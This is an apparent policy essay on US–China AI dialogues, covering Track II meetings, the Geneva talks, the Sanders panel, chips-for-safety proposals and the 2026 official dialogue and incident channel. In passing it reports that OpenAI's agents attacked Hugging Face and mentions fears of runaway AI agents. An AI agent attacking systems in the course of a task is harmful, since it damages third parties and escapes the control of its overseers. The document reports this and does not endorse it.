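Some American hawks believe that China uses negotiations to delay change. Kimmel agrees that it probably does in some fields, but he thinks either government may be tempted to use talks to have something to announce at a summit, to look like a responsible power, or to delay binding rules. These are plausible motives for official talks rather than documented uses of an AI dialogue. Unofficial talks are a weaker excuse for delay because nobody expects them to produce binding rules, but a government could still cite them to show that it is doing something.

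There is firmer evidence that Beijing has sought looser US export controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. According to Singer, the US brought technical experts to the official talks in Geneva in 2024, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the controls lifted. In a "chips for safety" deal, Washington would ease the controls in return for Chinese promises on AI safety.

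Singer and Sheehan both reject trading chips for promises on AI safety. Sheehan argues that AI safety problems keep changing, and that a government which works on them only as a concession will do so half-heartedly. A column in the Jewish World Review also opposes the trade. It cites Concordia AI's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year. China therefore has plenty of room to improve without receiving chips in return.

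The Geneva talks showed what the Chinese government wanted from the US government, but not whether Chinese participants in Track II talks seek the same bargain. Experts who discuss chips and safety at one meeting could easily suggest it, however. Guest and Williams are unsure whether export controls should be on a Track II agenda at all.

### The company talks and the Sanders panel

In January 2024, the Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Chinese side included people from Tsinghua University and other state institutions, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. An unsigned commentary in Weekly Voice called the companies naive and warned that China could use such meetings to spy and to press for limits on American technology. It also argued that the United States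 and its allies should agree on a common position before companies held private talks.

The commentary does not identify any secret that the companies gave away, and it acknowledges that the American and British governments reportedly knew of the meetings. Its argument about a common position is stronger because it does not depend on spying. A company that discusses policy proposals may reveal what its government would accept, even if every participant is honest.

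The panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the Capitol on 29 April 2026 provoked a louder dispute. Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance joined two Western scientists by video. Anyone could watch live, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), so it was not a private Track II meeting. Domino Theory reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". Joe Grogan, a former adviser to President Trump, wrote in Townhall's *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington* (2026) that Sanders was giving a platform to an adversary's officials. Sanders answered that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US,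 Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

A public panel is unlikely to leak secrets, so the charge must be that the Chinese state used it for its own ends. Both guests have official connections. Xue chairs an AI governance committee backed by China's science ministry, as Fox News pointed out, and Zeng has worked with him on it. The transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* shows that Xue called talk of a US–China race inaccurate and described Chinese regulation as balanced, though imperfect. Both remarks would have pleased Beijing. But Zeng said that nobody knew how to keep superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe, and he stood by a call to stop its development, which would restrain Chinese laboratories too.

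Some critics claimed much more than this record shows. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* alleged that Beijing "appears to be orchestrating" a campaign against American data centres through Sanders. Sanders does want a moratorium on new data centres, but sharing a goal with Beijing does not prove that he is acting for it. Grogan writes that 12 groups opposed to data centres had received $39 million from foreign donors, but does not say that the donors were Chinese or connected to the panel.

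Sanders then urged Trump and Xi, in the *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* from his office, to let top scientists share technical information. A more practical objection to this proposal is that, without limits like those of IAPS and Singer, the scientists could share details that help a rival.

### Chinese suspicions and American interests

Chinese officials have their own reasons for suspicion. Kimmel reports that Chinese state media have accused Washington of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. He thinks Beijing may see proposals for a joint pause in AI training as a covert way to contain China, since a pause would suit whichever country was ahead. American policy gives this suspicion some support, because the United States has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organizations. A researcher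 from the academy could therefore be asked to share safety methods with a country that limits what the academy may buy.

American companies also have commercial interests in these talks. Singer favors using their expertise but warns governments to keep those interests in mind. For example, a developer might recommend safety tests that its own models already pass and its competitors' models do not.

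The funders openly want to influence policy, and a Chinese security official could quote Founders Pledge's case for the dialogues as proof of foreign interference. The charity suggests bringing in funders from neutral countries and asking Chinese participants what they think instead of telling them what to do. Guest and colleagues also recommend non-partisan funding. Founders Pledge notes that some dialogues seem to lean slightly liberal, so American conservatives may reasonably ask whose views the US team represents.

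## Whether governments use what the dialogues produce

Participants can learn something true and keep every secret, yet change nothing, because the decisions belong to officials who may never hear about the meeting. A dialogue can reach those officials in four main ways:

- Participants brief them afterwards, as Americans reportedly did in 2020 when they passed on the Chinese military's fear of an attack.
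- Participants take government jobs and bring what they have learned with them.
- Officials or standards bodies borrow text that a dialogue has written, such as a definition.
- Officials ask participants to try out an idea on the other side before either government has to stand behind it.

Briefings and soundings depend on personal contacts, which lose value when an election replaces the people in office. Text that governments borrow from the dialogues lasts longer and is easier to trace, since anyone can compare the two documents.

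### Weak routes in Washington

Yaqi Li argues in an essay for China Focus that the dialogues' results rarely reach American policymakers. He says the people involved in the dialogues and the think tanks that shape congressional hearings and White House strategy belong to separate professional circles that have little contact. Foundations that care about AI safety fund the dialogues, while the think tanks rely more on government contracts and on donors close to the defence industry, and mainly want to preserve America's lead.

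Li considers the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary more precise than anything the US government has written on AI terms. Yet nobody is responsible for passing its definitions to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops American technical standards. He proposes liaisons at the institute and its Chinese counterpart, and he wants Congress to invite dialogue participants to brief it.

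His account is plausible, but he does not say how many participants have briefed Congress or joined the government. His main example of a move into government is Jade Leung, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford and later became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. Her move shows that researchers can carry ideas into government, but she joined the British government, and the ideas did not come from a US–China dialogue.

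Lessons from the dialogues probably have a better chance of reaching Chinese regulators than American ones. Li argues that members of China's AI safety association have more influence at home than their American counterparts because the association has ties to the state.

R. David Edelman defended the dialogues when Ryan Hass raised the sceptics' case in their Brookings interview. He said officials have no time for 100 hours of talks or a 50-page study on every question, so they rely on outsiders for ideas. He compared the deniability of Track II to that of a United Nations group of experts on cybersecurity he had taken part in. But governments had set up the UN process themselves, so they had more reason to read its results than those of a privately funded dialogue.

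Edelman and Li could both be right, since officials may benefit from deniable ideas and still have no routine for collecting them. Edelman named no decision that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had changed. He also conceded that a Track II dialogue can never claim more access than official talks.

### The failure in Geneva

The first official talks on AI, in May 2024, were a good test of whether unofficial talks prepare the way for official ones. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had been meeting for more than four years, and in April Hass and Colin Kahl had published "Laying the Groundwork for US-China AI Dialogue".

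In Geneva, the Americans nevertheless wanted to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese wanted to discuss export controls. Hass later called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation, because the two sides had not agreed on an agenda beforehand.

The unofficial participants may have failed to foresee this mismatch, or they may have warned officials who ignored them. Chinese officials may also have known what the Americans wanted to discuss but preferred to talk about chips, in which case better briefings would not have made the meeting more successful.

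### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had refused for years to make the Track 1.5 nuclear dialogue official, so even a short statement by the two leaders was a notable step.

Accounts of the agreement's origins differ. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with producing it, whereas Singer writes that those talks brought no meaningful progress. Kimmel mentions official work in 2024 on nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders order and direct the use of nuclear weapons. None of the three credits Track II. This is weak evidence against the dialogues, because none set out to trace the idea's origins and officials rarely acknowledge such influence. Still, organizers need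 better proof before they claim the agreement as a success.

The agreement also left most of the difficult questions open. In May 2026, Sun Chenghao of CISS, a Track II organizer, proposed extending it to Britain, France and Russia and adding detailed rules for assessing risks. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on which uses to rule out. Organizers usually claim that official texts build on their work, but here Sun was building on an official text.

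### Washington turns away in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. The unofficial meetings continued while his administration moved further from AI safety diplomacy. The official steps below come from Li's essay.

| Date in 2025 | What the US government did | Unofficial contacts around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February | Refused, along with Britain, to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit | The Brookings and Tsinghua teams proposed 20 new glossary terms in Munich |
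| 3 June | Renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Carnegie and CISS had held an online Track II in April |
| 23 July | Published an AI Action Plan to promote American AI abroad and counter Chinese influence in international bodies | IDAIS scientists issued their Shanghai statement two days later |
| 24 September | Rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the UN Security Council, through the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios | The digital economy group met in Beijing in October |

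Li explains this resilience by comparing AI with climate change. Cooperation on climate relied on sponsorship by presidents and their envoys, and it shrank when Trump withdrew that support in his first term. The AI dialogues were privately funded and did not need official approval. This supports the claim that Track II can keep a conversation going when a government loses interest. But the dialogues' survival does not show that officials paid attention to them, and there is no sign that the meetings slowed the American turn.

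### The return of official talks

Before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Li wrote that there might be no official framework for AI cooperation during Trump's presidency. At the summit, the two leaders agreed to set one up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks one of the summit's three most important achievements and said they could begin within four to eight weeks.

They began after about eighteen. On 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York for trade talks, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the AI part in one sentence. Wallstreetcn's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026) carries a later text in which the Chinese commerce ministry confirmed that the two men lead the new dialogue and had held its first session during that trade round. AI was the seventh of ten items in the ministry's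 summary, after coal and financial services.

At the Washington summit later that week, the two governments announced the dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but they used different names for the dialogue. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said that both sides had adopted Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese statement still called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the two texts in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference is small, but it suggests that American claims of a shared vocabulary should be checked against the Chinese version.

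A larger gap concerns the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that, by mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

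Kimmel describes how such a channel can fail even after it has been set up. When a Chinese balloon flew over the United States in 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the two militaries' crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

Unofficial experts' crisis exercises and draft guidelines for investigating accidents with AI weapons could help officials decide what counts as an incident. If officials used them for this, it would be a clear example of governments using what the dialogues produce.

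On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The committee was likely to be sympathetic, since it had published the recommendations of the digital economy Track II. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An official exchange of testing methods would not require either country to make its companies test their models.

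Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His wording shifted between "any military decisions" and "major" operations, and the second would exclude many uses of an autonomous weapon. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. China defines an unacceptable autonomous weapon so narrowly that it could accept either of Bessent's wordings without giving up much.

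The new dialogue has therefore held at least one session, but as part of a trade negotiation. The governments had promised another by the end of November. Two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the governments had not announced a separate date for it, and AsiaOne's account of the summit mentions no such session. It is unclear whether the technical exchange Bessent described has begun.

Using a trade channel has a drawback. Kimmel had advised the governments to keep disputes over export controls in their economic talks and out of the AI safety dialogue. Now the same two men handle both subjects, which makes it easier to propose a "chips for safety" bargain. So far Washington has moved away from such a bargain. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data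 centres.

### Groundwork, alarm or trade

Alarm at what new AI systems can do to computer networks is a simpler explanation for this return than years of unofficial talks, though organizers could say the talks made it easier. By May 2026, models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Singer notes that Bessent was warning of large-scale AI attacks on American banks.

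Bessent's description of the talks fits this explanation. In May he said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. In September he named runaway AI agents and non-state hackers among the main risks, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He also discussed a recent case in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chinese experts had noticed the same developments. On the eve of the Beijing summit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, cited Mythos as an example of how fast the risks were growing.

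The timing also favours alarm as the explanation for why the two governments returned to the subject in 2026. The dialogues ran throughout 2025 without producing official talks, so they cannot by themselves explain the change. Supporters of the dialogues can more plausibly argue that they shaped what the governments discussed once they were ready to talk.

There is some evidence that governments use what the dialogues produce. On 12 May, two days before Trump and Xi met, Xiao Qian of CISS published a list of narrow areas for cooperation, including communication about AI incidents and technical exchanges on safety testing. The governments agreed on an incident channel in September, and Bessent put testing on the agenda in November. But Cai Cuihong of Fudan University made similar proposals in the same week as Xiao, and crisis hotlines date from the Cold War, so officials could have thought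 of an incident channel without him.

Trade diplomacy may have mattered as much as either of the other two explanations. Relations had become steadier since the trade truce of October 2025, and the two presidents were meeting often and needed results to announce each time. An AI dialogue was easy to add to a negotiation already under way. The three explanations are compatible, since fear of cyberattacks could have made AI urgent while trade talks provided the occasion and unofficial experts supplied some of the ideas.

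Evidence of groundwork has to be something that would be unlikely without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an incident channel had a 90 percent chance of appearing on the agenda if the dialogues had shaped it, and an 80 percent chance if they had not. Finding it there multiplies the odds in favour of their influence by only

0.90 / 0.80 ≈ 1.1.

A peculiar definition from the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary might have a 20 percent chance of appearing in an official text if the dialogues had shaped that text, but only a 1 percent chance if they had not. Finding the definition there would multiply the odds that the dialogues shaped the text by 20.

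Researchers could therefore look for wording from the glossary in the rules for the incident channel, or for briefing notes that proposed the channel before the cyber alarm of spring 2026. They could also check whether Bessent and He recruit their advisers from the dialogues. If the official agenda follows the latest hacking incidents and shrinks when fear of them fades, alarm will be the better explanation. The Shenzhen agreement on military decisions slightly favours the groundwork explanation, because military AI was the subject of the first dialogues and has little to do with hacking. But the agreement also extends the nuclear agreement of 2024, and the governments could have made that extension without outside help.

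### What former negotiators expect

Kimmel's small poll, published shortly before the September summit, also shows which subjects official talks might handle. Respondents rated each topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that a government dialogue would make meaningful progress) and for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI. The former officials among them had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden.

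The former officials put two topics above 50 percent for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which the governments had already reached an agreement, and the other was using new AI models to find and fix security flaws in open-source software. The Track II group, which was more hopeful, also considered the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were AI help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons; biosecurity controls on models; dangers from non-state actors; and nuclear risk.

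These results are too fragile to support a precise ranking. In a group of seven, one person changing a rating from 2 to 4 moves the average by almost 0.3 points on a five-point scale, which could push a topic across the midpoint. Kimmel found his respondents through contacts and referrals, not by random sampling. No Chinese officials took part, although their views would help decide whether any topic was feasible.

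The gap between the groups is still plausible because their experiences differ. Negotiators remember China suspending military and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. They also remember the two governments promising in 2015 not to support the theft of trade secrets through hacking, a promise Kimmel calls short-lived and unenforceable. Track II participants have spent more time with the technical problems and with Chinese experts who want to solve them. They may be better at identifying useful steps the two countries could take, but the former officials are probably better at predicting whether the governments will take them.

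Kimmel wants AI safety experts to adapt their proposals for officials who have sat through years of fruitless talks, and he wants governments to take more interest in the Track II meetings. He also suggests that Washington ask the public for comments on the AI talks, as it did for its new trade board with China after the May summit. Published comments would also make it easier to study which proposals governments adopt, because they would record each proposal's author and date before any government adopted it.
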